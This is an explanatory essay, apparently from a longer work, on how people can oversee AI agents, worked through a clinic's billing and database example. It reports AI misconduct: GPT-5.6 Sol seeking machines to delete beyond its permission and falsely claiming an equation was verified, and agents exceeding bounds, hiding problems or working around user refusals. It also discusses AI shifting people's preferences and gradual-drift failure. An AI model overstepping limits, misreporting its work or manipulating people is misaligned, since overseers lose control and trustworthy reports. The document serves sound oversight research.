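The US Food and Drug Administration has a formal procedure for approving changes to medical devices in advance, including devices that use AI. Normally a manufacturer needs the agency's permission for any significant change to a device. Under a 2022 law, the agency can authorize a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make, such as using images from a new scanner to retrain a program that reads X-rays. It also explains how it will make and test each change,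 what results the change must achieve, and what the risks are. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan and meet its criteria without a new submission, but still needs one for significant changes outside the plan.

This would suit the clinic's billing rules. The manager could approve any later adjustment to the rules for repeat appointments, provided that a trial run on last year's claims shows fewer errors and changes no patient's bill by more than $20. It would not have helped with the virtual machines, because people don't write test protocols for changes they don't expect.

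A trigger works only if someone notices that it has fired. Often this is the agent, which may regard its new check as a detail. Sun and colleagues gave OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, a separate review of each change of approach, to check whether the change needs further testing, disclosure or the user's approval. In one research task, the agent's fallback after a failure had altered how the experiment was randomized. The review caught this, told the user and restored the original method. The researchers tried only five cases, but in all five, Codex without the reviews did not disclose the key problem. Each small change may fall below the trigger, so a reviewer also has to compare the agent's current course with the original plan to catch gradual drift.

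Designing the software to ask the user more often seems to help keep agents within bounds. In Qu and colleagues' tests, agents running on OpenHands, which by default asks before continuing, went out of bounds in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three products that were more permissive. The products also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap, and the extra questions encourage users to approve by reflex.

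Refusals can also be ambiguous. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A "deny" button doesn't show whether the user means "you may not read the password file" or "do nothing that requires a password."

### Checking just before acting, and reporting afterward

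A plan can also become wrong while the agent follows it exactly. Suppose staff compare the two databases on Friday and the manager approves deleting the old one on Monday. On Tuesday a receptionist still logged in to the old system adds 40 appointments, which are lost when the agent deletes the database on Wednesday. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The remedy is to block new entries in the old database, confirm that nothing has changed since the comparison, and only then delete it.

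Such a check covers only the facts that somebody thought to list, so it would still miss the pharmacy's forgotten software. It also has to be able to stop the job. GPT-5.6 Sol discovered that the machines it had permission to delete were not where it expected, and went looking for others. Software outside the agent would have stopped it by rejecting any delete command for a machine not on the approved list.

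Finally, the agent can report every departure when it finishes. Having the agent write the report itself is the simplest method but also the least reliable. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol changing a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it knew this was false. A report based on a complete log of the agent's actions is better. To get a complete log, Qu and colleagues had to record the agents' use of built-in tools separately from the commands they typed, because edits made with those tools don't pass through the command line. Testing the finished work doesn't replace the log, because tests can miss departures. Sun and colleagues made 500 changes that contradicted software's written requirements, and the existing tests passed after every one.

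If the agent reports only at the end, the clinic can still correct the billing rules, but it is too late to save the old database. The clinic would do better to require a report before step 3 that lists everything the agent has done differently from the plan so far. The report would need only one line to mention the reversed check, and the manager could still refuse the deletion.

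## How results are judged afterward, and what distorts the judgment

The manager can judge the clinic's new billing rules only by their results. She has to observe the result, estimate what would have happened otherwise, trace the difference to a decision, separate skill from luck, and decide how to respond.

### Reviewing the billing change

Suppose the agent changed the rules for repeat appointments but not for first appointments. The clinic sends insurers 1,000 claims of each kind a month, and the manager compares the month before the change with the month after.

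| | Claims refused before | Claims refused after |
|---|---|---|
| First appointments (old rules in both months) | 40 | 32 |
| Repeat appointments (new rules in the second month) | 60 | 36 |

Refusals are easy to count, but a rule can reduce them by leaving out legitimate charges, so she should check the total amount billed as well. She also has to wait for the insurers' answers, which can take months.

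Refusals fell by 32 in all, but the agent may not deserve credit for the whole improvement. They also fell by a fifth for first appointments, where the rules stayed the same, perhaps because an insurer became less strict. If the same cause would also have cut refusals for repeat appointments by a fifth, from 60 to 48, then the new rules prevented only 12.

The manager then has to work out which decision led to those 12. The agent may have changed three rules at once, one of which prevented 20 refusals while another caused eight. It may also have departed from the plan she approved, in which case the plan deserves no credit. The clinic can run the same claims through its software with one rule switched back and see which bills change, but this won't show how the insurers would have responded to those bills.

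The difference of 12 claims could also be luck. Counts like these vary from month to month by roughly their square root, which is 6 for a count of 36. The estimate of 48 is less certain because it combines three such counts, so the typical error in the difference is about 14. The manager would need about six months of claims from before the change and six from after it for an average gain of 12 a month to reach twice its typical error. Even a real gain can be partly luck if the rules worked for a different reason than the agent expected. She can check this only if the plan stated the agent's reasons.

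How much evidence she needs depends on what she wants to do. She risks little by keeping the rules for a few more months, even if the gain was due to chance. She needs more evidence to let the agent change billing rules without asking, because she would be trusting all its future changes. If the rules had made things worse and she wanted the developer to pay, she would need more than a bad month to show that the decision was bad.

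### Replaying a failure with one step changed

Tracing a failure to a decision is harder when an agent has taken dozens of steps. In a simulation, researchers can return to an earlier step and run the job again from there. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA* with 62 failed jobs from the simulated back office of an online shop. One such job was working out what the shop owed a customer for late deliveries. They gave an AI model the full record of a failed job, told it that the job had failed, and asked it to choose one step and replace the agent's action there. They then restored the simulation to the moment before that step, put in the new action, and let the original agent finish the job alone five times.

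An agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without any help. When Canale and Soulis restarted jobs at random steps and left the agent's action unchanged, 27.7% of the attempts succeeded. Someone who fixes one step, reruns the job and sees it work may therefore wrongly credit the fix. To correct for this, they also replayed jobs from the same step without the fix, and subtracted that success rate from the rate with the fix. On this measure the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points and the worst, Claude Haiku 5.5, by 32.3. The gap between them could be due to chance, because the test included only 62 failures.

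A failure doesn't always have one decisive mistake. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, changing the action at either step may save the job. The step where a fix works may not be where the problem began, so a successful replay doesn't show who or what was at fault. The models' diagnoses of individual failures were also not very consistent. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step 74% of the time.

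The researchers also tested whether a model that can explain a failure afterward can prevent it during the run. A supervising model followed a recorded job step by step. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the action go ahead or replace it, but it could replace only one action per job. The researchers did not tell it which jobs would fail, and they mixed in 25 that would succeed.

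Four models both supervised the agent live and diagnosed its failures afterward. GPT-6.1 Sol was clearly worse at live supervision, which raised success on the 62 failures by 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 when it diagnosed them afterward. It tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake after reading it. The other three models each did about as well live as afterward. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, raised success by 45.5 points live and 47.1 afterward.

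Knowing that a job had failed therefore gave most of these models surprisingly little advantage. Even so, anyone choosing a live supervisor should test it on live supervision. Both conclusions rest on one simulation with small agents, and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single agent. The researchers also kept only failures that the agents repeated reliably, and one-off accidents are presumably harder to diagnose. The clinic could replay its billing software in a similar way, but it can't undo the effect on a patient who has already opened the wrong bill.

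### What a clean record shows

Reviewers learn least about rare harms when they judge results afterward. Suppose one billing agent sends a seriously harmful batch of bills, such as one that reveals a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, once in 1,000 batches, and a safer agent does so once in 10,000. The riskier agent has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of completing 300 batches without such harm, and the safer agent has a 97% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰).

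At one batch per working day, 300 batches take more than a year. If the manager initially thought she was equally likely to have either agent, 300 clean batches would raise the probability that she has the safer one only from 50% to 57%. A clean record would be ten times as likely with the safer agent as with the riskier one only after about 2,560 batches, or ten years of work.

She would learn much more from a single harmful batch. The chance of at least one harmful batch in 300 is 26% for the riskier agent and 3% for the safer one, so seeing one would raise the probability that she has the riskier agent from 50% to 90%, but only after a patient had been harmed.

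These figures also assume that the agent stays the same and that nobody, including the agent, manipulates the results. If the developer replaces the underlying model after eight months, the manager largely has to start counting again. She can learn faster by also counting near misses, such as batches in which the agent attached the wrong file and an automatic check stopped it. Airlines collect near-miss reports for the same reason.

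### Knowing how it turned out

A lack of evidence can distort the reviewer's judgment, and so can knowing the result. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was after learning it.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003) reports classic experiments in which students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account. Others were also told which outcome had occurred, but Fischhoff varied the outcome they were told, so it was often false. In one group, students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, and those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across 24 such comparisons, being told an outcome always made it seem more likely,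 by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still rated its likelihood 9.2 points too high. In a third, students guessed how people who did not know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

The outcome students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who read of a British victory gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after defeats. The same thing could easily happen when the manager reads the agent's log. A note that one insurer's codes look unusual is easy to miss among 4,000 other lines, but after that insurer refuses 200 claims, the note looks like a warning anybody should have noticed.

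Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success was a 2021 study that repeated the second experiment with 890 people, and the failures are from 2024 and 2025. The wider literature supports the effect more strongly. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, cites reviews of 122 and 95 studies and treats the bias as real and significant, but not so strong that it decides every case.

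The bias can affect who gets the blame. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, had 76 Stanford students judge whether a city should pay $100,000 a year for someone to operate a drawbridge in winter. Without an operator, ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood costing $1 million, so hiring one was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the students acting as a planning committee, 24% wanted to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after a flood that an operator would have prevented. They heard almost the same evidence, and 57% of them held the city responsible for not hiring one.

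The judge also warned about half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of ways in which events could have gone differently. This made little difference: 56% of them found the city liable, compared with 58% of the others. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reports more promising results for an instruction to jurors, so the wording or timing may matter. Hindsight may not explain the whole gap, because the flood study was small and a trial, unlike a planning meeting, encourages people to look for someone to blame.

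### When the odds are known

Outcome bias can distort a judgment even when the reviewer knows exactly how likely each result was. In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, though 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Of the eight students asked whether the outcome should affect their ratings, seven said it should not.

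Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a larger gap than in the original study. Only 44 thought the outcome should not count, and even among them, ratings were higher after a success.

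Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments resembles the manager's choice of how far to trust her agent. They asked 111 students to imagine a partner choosing between two decks of cards to draw from, where a red card would win the student and the partner $20 each. One deck was half red, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version, the partner drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, but not after a red one.

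When the partner won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them and one became less willing. When the partner lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The students gave more trust to the partner who had reasoned worse. An agent could likewise gain wider permissions from the clinic because of a lucky quarter.

### Reviewing the process

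The *business judgment rule* in American corporate law partly addresses these biases. A court presumes that a company's directors informed themselves before a decision, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Shareholders who sue over a bad decision have to rebut that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in gathering information. If they can't, the court doesn't ask whether the decision was wise, however much money it lost. One reason for the rule is that directors who had to pay for every failed venture would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take.

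Directors can also lose under the rule when their decision turned out well. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's highest court ruled against the directors of Trans Union. They had agreed to sell the company for far more than the market value of its shares, but they had decided after a two-hour meeting, without reading the sale agreement.

The clinic could review the billing change this way, by asking whether the agent tested the new rules on last year's claims and whether the manager read the test results before approving the change. These questions are easier to answer than they would be for a board of directors, because the log preserves much of what the agent had seen when it acted.

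The clinic could hide the result by having someone assess the file as it stood on the day of approval. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a similar proposal for courts, in which jurors would judge a defendant's care before learning about the accident. They point out that jurors would almost certainly know an accident had occurred. The clinic can avoid this problem by mixing in files from changes that went well.

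*Process Orientation*, a forum post by a software manager, recommends evaluating employees by how they make decisions, and quotes a colleague's advice to "judge the shot while the ball is in the air". The post still counts results, because over many decisions they show which ways of deciding work. Without that check, reviewing the process rewards neat paperwork, and an agent could pass every review by attaching a thorough-looking test to each bad idea.

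The rule also suits some decisions better than others. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so one failed venture need not ruin them. Courts don't give the same latitude to a driver who injures a pedestrian, and the clinic's patients are more like the pedestrian than like the shareholders.

### When the result should count

*Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts often go too far in ignoring results and should admit evidence of them more often, because a result is informative whenever a bad decision is more likely to produce it than a good one is. In one of its cases, a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and said afterward that the man had moved quickly, as if for a weapon. The driver was unarmed. Most of the judges on a federal appeals court held that the jury should not learn this, because the officer could not have known it. The dissenting judges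 thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

This reasoning is strongest in the situation that *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) describes, where the person being judged was in a position to know the risk and now has a reason not to be fully frank about it.

An agent that reports on its own work can be in that position. Suppose it reports that it tested the new rules on last year's claims, and insurers then refuse a third of the bills. If she has only the agent's word for the test, the refusals are a good reason to doubt that it took place. If she reran the test herself and it passed, the refusals suggest the insurers changed something, and she has no new reason to distrust the agent. A complete log reduces the need to infer what the agent did from the results, but it may not show why the agent chose what it did.

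### Moral luck

Now suppose the reviewer knows everything. Managers at two clinics each approve deleting an old database without any check. One clinic loses its records and the other loses nothing. Does the manager whose clinic lost its records deserve more blame?

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem *moral luck* in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel began with the principle that we can fairly judge people only for what they control. Yet we blame a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian far more than one who meets nobody on the way home, although only chance separates them. Nagel saw no easy solution, because luck also shapes people's characters and the situations they face. If we ignored everything outside their control, we would have almost nothing left to judge.

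Williams was more interested in how people see their own acts. He described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would still think less of the driver if he felt only what a bystander feels. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret.

Some philosophers reply that results affect blame only as evidence of how reckless somebody was, which we usually can't see. This would explain most everyday judgments, but it gives no reason to treat the two managers differently, since the reviewer knows that they were equally careless. Michael Zimmerman argues that the unlucky person is responsible for more things but is no more blameworthy. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues instead that causing harm adds to what a wrongdoer deserves, partly because people feel much guiltier about harm they have done than about harm they only risked.

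In practice, the law is often consistent with Moore's view. In England, dangerous driving carries up to two years in prison, and causing death by dangerous driving carries up to life. Baron and Hershey defend such rules on the practical grounds that courts rarely know exactly what the defendant knew and that the severity of the harm is a clue to the degree of negligence.

The clinics can settle much of this without answering the philosophical question. Only the unlucky manager has patients to call and records to rebuild, but both managers are equally likely to lose records the next time they approve a deletion, so both need the same retraining or the same limits on what they may approve.

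## Results that arrive late or in small pieces

An agent keeps making decisions while its manager waits for the result of an earlier one. *Latency* is the number of decisions it makes before the manager can use that result to correct it. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 small decisions a day, such as which code to put on a line of a bill. If feedback takes an hour, the agent will make about 42 decisions in that time. If feedback takes six months, as it can when an insurer disputes a claim, the agent will make about 180,000, and any bad habit will affect all of them.

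The clinic can limit how many decisions a new billing rule affects before the insurers respond, even if they respond no faster. If the agent applies the rule to one line in a hundred, the rule affects 1,800 decisions during a six-month wait instead of 180,000. However, a smaller trial is less likely to reveal rare faults.

### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, described a case in which learning from results is good enough. In a *low-stakes setting*, no small number of decisions matters much, and people care only about average behavior over a long time. Developers can then keep collecting data on what the AI does and retraining it. When circumstances change, the AI may do badly for a while, but each mistake does little harm and further training corrects it, so developers don't have to anticipate every tricky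 situation. This also requires that the AI can't quickly corrupt its own training or seize control from people.

Christiano's formal version uses the number of decisions T, the latency k, and a quantity ρ that limits the damage one decision can do. If the AI gives some output now and behaves exactly as people want ever after, everything that follows has a total expected value. ρ is the most that this total can vary with the choice of output, so it includes a decision's late effects as well as its immediate ones.

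The goal is for the AI to achieve a total value within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system, one that does what people want, would have. O(ρk√T) means at most some fixed multiple of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the number of decisions, an AI that makes 100 times as many decisions may fall short by only ten times as much in total, or a tenth as much per decision.

The product ρk is roughly the damage the AI can do before anyone can retrain it. If that is as large as everything at stake, limiting the damage to some multiple of it rules nothing out. Each decision can do at most ρ damage, so T decisions can never do more than ρT. Leaving aside the fixed multiple, Christiano's limit is stricter than this only when T is larger than k². At the clinic, with a latency of 42, that takes 1,764 decisions, or less than two days. With a latency of 180,000, it takes 32.4 billion decisions, or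 about 89,000 years.

The second figure partly reflects how loose the limit is. For simple learning problems, there are methods whose shortfall grows only with ρ√(kT), which falls below the trivial limit after six months. Even with these methods, the clinic's agent could lose 70% of the maximum in its first year. If ρ is enormous, as it is for deleting the only copy of the patient records, no latency is short enough.

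Christiano acknowledged two gaps. The mathematical guarantee holds for simple learning problems but not for neural networks, though he expected them to behave similarly. The second gap is that nobody can compute the true value of a decision whose results take years to appear, so he settled for an AI that does as well as an aligned one in expectation. This brings back part of the problem that the low-stakes setting was meant to avoid, because someone still has to score such decisions before their results are in.

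### Harm in small pieces

Decisions that each matter little can still add up to a disaster. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would take thousands of days and happen in tiny pieces. AI could still do great harm, because people might not understand any of the pieces. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan that, if alignment fails, he expects the world to "gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to a rich person whose instructions to subordinates never lead to anything, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold accountable.

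The low-stakes guarantee does not protect against this, because it assumes that developers score each decision correctly. If their measure misses a small harm in every decision, retraining never removes it, and the total harm grows in proportion to T instead of √T.

Suppose two billing codes are both defensible for many appointments, and the agent always picks the one that pays $3 more. On 100 such bills per working day, this costs patients and insurers about $75,000 a year, yet each bill passes review. The manager could find the pattern only by looking at totals, for instance by having a person code a random sample of appointments without seeing the agent's choices and then comparing the two totals. But she would think to do this only if she already suspected this kind of harm.

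One reader of Christiano's proposal later thought that existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes case. The reader added that many stories of AI catastrophe now involve a deceptive AI that changes the world abruptly, and took this as a sign that people worry less about gradual failure.

This is partly right. Developers have become good at training models to give answers people approve of, and retraining does fix many faults that users report. But this evidence comes from decisions that people can judge soon afterward. Another reader noted that if retraining spares the AI from having to generalize to new situations, the training signal must score those unfamiliar decisions correctly. The popularity of abrupt scenarios also shows only what people fear most. A slow failure that nobody understands would produce few complaints, so an absence of complaints is weak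 evidence that developers have solved the problem.

### Early stand-ins for late results

Instead of waiting for the final result, a reviewer can judge by an earlier measure that usually goes along with it. Doctors call this a *surrogate endpoint*. For example, a cancer trial may measure tumor shrinkage because survival takes years to observe.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the classic warning about relying on early results. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs suppress the extra beats. The researchers gave these drugs to 2,309 patients, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 75% of them. They then randomly assigned those patients to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 7.7% of patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died within an average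 of ten months, compared with 3.0% of those on placebo. Journal Watch gave the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

Every patient in the comparison had already responded well by the early measure, so anyone judging the drugs by heartbeats alone would have called them a success. Extra beats predicted death, but suppressing the beats didn't prevent deaths, and the drugs did harm in some other way the researchers couldn't explain.

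Economists try to reduce this risk by combining several early measures. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use older data on both the early measures and the late result to learn how well the measures predict the result. They then run an experiment, record only the early measures, and calculate how much the treatment changes the *predicted* late result.

At the clinic, the late result is an insurer's refusal, and the early measures could be automatic rejections by the insurer's website and phone calls from confused patients. Suppose that in past years each extra rejection was associated with 1.5 more refusals, and each extra call with 0.5 more. If new billing rules cut rejections by ten a month and calls by four, the index predicts 17 fewer refusals.

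The method needs three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: nothing else explains the difference in early measures between the treated and untreated groups. The clinic can ensure this by applying the new rules to a random half of its claims.
- *Surrogacy*: once the early measures are known, knowing who was treated gives no further help in predicting the late result. This fails if the new rules produce vague descriptions that get past the website but that the insurer's staff later refuse.
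- *Comparability*: the early measures predict the late result as well in the experiment as in the older data. This fails if the insurer has since changed its website.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job program for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The index gave an estimate of 6.1 points, using only the first 18 months of Riverside data and a prediction model built on three other places in California. Assuming that the effect seen in the first 18 months would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the early gains faded.

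The result is impressive, but the economists could check it only because nine years had passed. When no data set records both the treatment and the late result, researchers can't use the data to test whether surrogacy holds. The economists hope that researchers will build a library of early measures that have worked for particular kinds of program.

Online companies have a lot of practice judging changes before the long-term results arrive. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined randomized experiments at Netflix. Conclusions drawn from 14 days of data matched those from 63 days about 95% of the time. Many of these matches were probably cases where neither period showed a clear effect, since the early data missed 21% to 35% of the changes that the later data would have supported.

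*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pools the knowledge of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. They agreed that an effect seldom changes from good to bad over time, but that such reversals are more common when companies change the quality of what users see. Facebook, for example, weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years.

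The experts also noted that companies usually stop obviously bad experiments early, so they know less about how well early measures predict the results of harmful changes. Those are the changes a reviewer of AI agents most needs to catch. An early measure can also become a poor guide to later results because people start aiming at it. One participant gave the example of a company that finds users who are active on day 7 tend to stay, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. This raises activity on day 7 without giving anyone a reason to stay.

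An agent that the clinic judges by website rejections could learn which wording gets past the website. The manager would do better to use rejections as an early warning and still follow some claims through to payment, even though that takes months. Sigerson and colleagues concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

### Judges who change while they wait

Long delays cause another problem when an action changes the person who will judge it. Suppose the manager learns about billing mainly from the agent's monthly reports, which focus on how many claims insurers paid. After two years she may see steady complaints from patients as normal and approve of results that would have alarmed her at the start.

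In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem mathematically. Standard methods assume that the AI is trying to satisfy a person's fixed preferences. Carroll and colleagues instead let the preferences change over time, partly because of what the AI does, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times.

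In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't believe in them at first and scores being shown one at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he then scores each further one at +100. Whether the AI should show him the theories depends on whether it uses the scores he gives before or after he becomes a believer.

| Whose judgment counts | What the highest-scoring AI does |
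|---|---|
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone. If he had started as a believer, it would keep him one, even if he later had doubts. |
| Bob at each moment | Converts him, if it has more than two steps. Over three steps the scores add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. |
| Bob at the end | Converts him, even if it has only one step |
| Every Bob he could become | Leaves him alone, because the two Bobs never agree on anything else |

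Advance approval is like judging an AI by what a person's earlier self wants, and after-the-fact review is like judging it by what their final self wants. Carroll and colleagues say that judging by the final self gives the AI "carte blanche" to influence people, because the earlier self's objections don't count. But relying on the earlier self can also cause harm. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot trained on what a user wants at the outset encourages his unhealthy ways of thinking, even though he might have come to question them.

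The rule in the last row, their own proposal, permits an AI's behavior only if every version of the person that could result prefers that behavior to the AI doing nothing. This protects Bob, but in many of their examples it prevents the AI from doing anything. Each of the eight rules they compared either allowed objectionable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

We can't tell which rule is right from the numbers alone. The same −100 and +100 could apply to a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves every later one. Most people would say the lessons benefited her but the conversion wronged Bob, so the scores must leave out whatever makes the two cases different.

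### Whether later approval justifies the act

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) defines a transformative experience as one that teaches you something you could learn only by having it, and also changes what you care about most. Having a child is often like this. Paul also imagines an offer to become a vampire. All your vampire friends love their new lives and urge you to accept, but becoming vampires may have changed what they want, so it is hard to know how much their delight should count.

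Governments face a milder version of this when they "nudge" people by changing how they present a choice. Many nudges aim to leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, pointed out that this test is ambiguous when the nudge itself produces the preferences people judge by. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that the test may have no single answer for life-changing decisions, since people might be happy whichever way they chose.

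That is a reason to doubt later approval as evidence. Approval is evidence that an act was good only if the person would have been less likely to approve of a worse one. If the agent's reports would have made the manager content with either good or bad billing rules, she can't tell from her contentment which she got. Christiano raised the same worry about whole societies in his conversation with Filan, saying that a society AI had led down a bad path would be "by construction now happy" with where it ended up.

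Still, it would be wrong to ignore everyone who has changed. Students are often grateful to teachers who changed their tastes, and patients to therapists who changed their habits, and their gratitude seems to count for something. These students and patients usually agreed to the process beforehand, even though they couldn't know exactly how it would change them. They also tend to stay grateful after learning how the teacher or therapist did it, whereas people who learn that someone flattered them into agreeing often take their agreement back.

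Neither test is perfect. The child at the piano may never have agreed to lessons, and a contented vampire knows how he became one. But together the tests suggest that later approval can support a change someone agreed to, but can't make up for agreement that nobody sought, so Bob's approval after his conversion doesn't excuse the AI that converted him.

The clinic's manager faces a less dramatic situation, and she can protect her judgment fairly easily. Before the new billing rules start, she can write down what would count as failure, such as more than ten complaints per 1,000 bills. She can also ask someone who hasn't been reading the agent's reports to review the results. Her limit may turn out to be too strict, because she will set it when she knows least about the new rules. But if she wants to relax it, she will have to do so openly and give the reviewer a reason.

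## Irreversible actions and the value of asking first

The clinic's manager can decide in advance what would count as failure for the billing rules, and change them back if they fail. But if she discovers a missing record after the agent has deleted the old database, she can do little about it. She therefore needs to learn of any problems with the copy before the deletion, and economists have worked out how much it is worth to wait for information of this kind.

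### A choice over two periods

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells one of Arrow and Fisher's examples. The authorities can keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it, and they can't yet tell what either choice will be worth. A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares the expected value of clearing the forest now with that of preserving it forever. But the authorities can also leave the forest alone for now and decide later, so clearing it has to be worth more than waiting, which is a harder test than being worth more than permanent preservation.

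The same reasoning applies to the clinic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copying went badly enough to leave a 30% chance that the new database lacks important records. If the copy is complete, deleting the old database saves the clinic $100,000, because it no longer pays for two systems. If the copy is incomplete, the deletion costs $200,000. Staff could find out within a month by comparing the two databases.

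| What the clinic does | Expected value, in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|
| Deletes the old database now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 |
| Never deletes it | 0 |
| Waits a month, then deletes it only if the copy is complete | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, minus the cost of the month |

Someone who compared only deleting now with never deleting would go ahead, because 10 is more than 0. Waiting is better than both unless the extra month costs more than 60.

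More generally, let U be the value of an irreversible act compared with never doing it. The *quasi-option value* is the expected gain from delaying the choice until more is known, before subtracting the cost of the delay:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the expected value, and max is the larger of two numbers. The first term is the expected value when the manager learns U before choosing, and the second is the expected value when she knows only the average. The difference is never negative, because a manager who learns U can still make the choice she would have made without knowing it. At the clinic, the difference is 70 − 10 = 60, which equals the expected loss that waiting avoids (30% of 200).

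Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains why the formula requires both a delay and new information. The option to postpone a decision is valuable only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime, and the information is valuable only if she can still act on it. Sunstein quotes Fisher's three conditions: future costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible.

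If any one of these conditions fails, the 60 disappears. If the manager already knew that the copy was complete, a month's delay would gain her nothing. If staff could not compare the databases, she would face the same 30% risk at the end of the month. And if the clinic could restore a deleted database for free, it could delete now, restore the database later to make the comparison, and lose nothing if records were missing.

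The theory is simplest for all-or-nothing choices like the deletion. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that some of the theory's conclusions change when people can choose how far to go.

### What the delay costs

A standard example from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book on investment separates what a firm gains by learning from what it loses by waiting. The firm can spend 1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 now, and next year the price will move to either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600 after costs, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773.

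*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) splits the gain of 173 into two parts. A firm that committed now to building next year, regardless of the price, would make only 545, so the delay itself costs about 55. Learning the price before deciding adds about 227. This 227 is the quasi-option value, while Dixit and Pindyck call the net gain of 173 the option value. Fisher argued that the two concepts were equivalent, but the 2015 paper shows that their values are equal only in special cases. The clinic's manager needs the net figure, so she should subtract the cost of running both systems from the 60.

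She also shouldn't add the 60 to her estimate as a separate benefit of the old database. The 60 is a quasi-option value, which measures how much better a decision becomes when people take account of what they will learn, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis. She already counts it when she compares deleting now with waiting.

### When people learn only by acting

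The manager can find out whether the copy is complete without deleting anything, but she has to send insurers some bills to find out how they will treat the new billing rules. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call the first case independent learning and the second dependent learning. Oil exploration can also involve dependent learning, because a company may have to drill to find out whether a field holds enough oil. If a company can learn only by going ahead, the prospect of learning becomes a reason to go ahead, at least on a small scale.

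Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common in environmental decisions. Biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties while its habitat still stands, and they learn nothing about the plant by clearing the habitat. Fisher and Hanemann also noted that the right choice under dependent learning varies with how much development is needed to get the information. A few exploratory wells may be enough, just as the clinic can try a billing rule on a small share of its claims.

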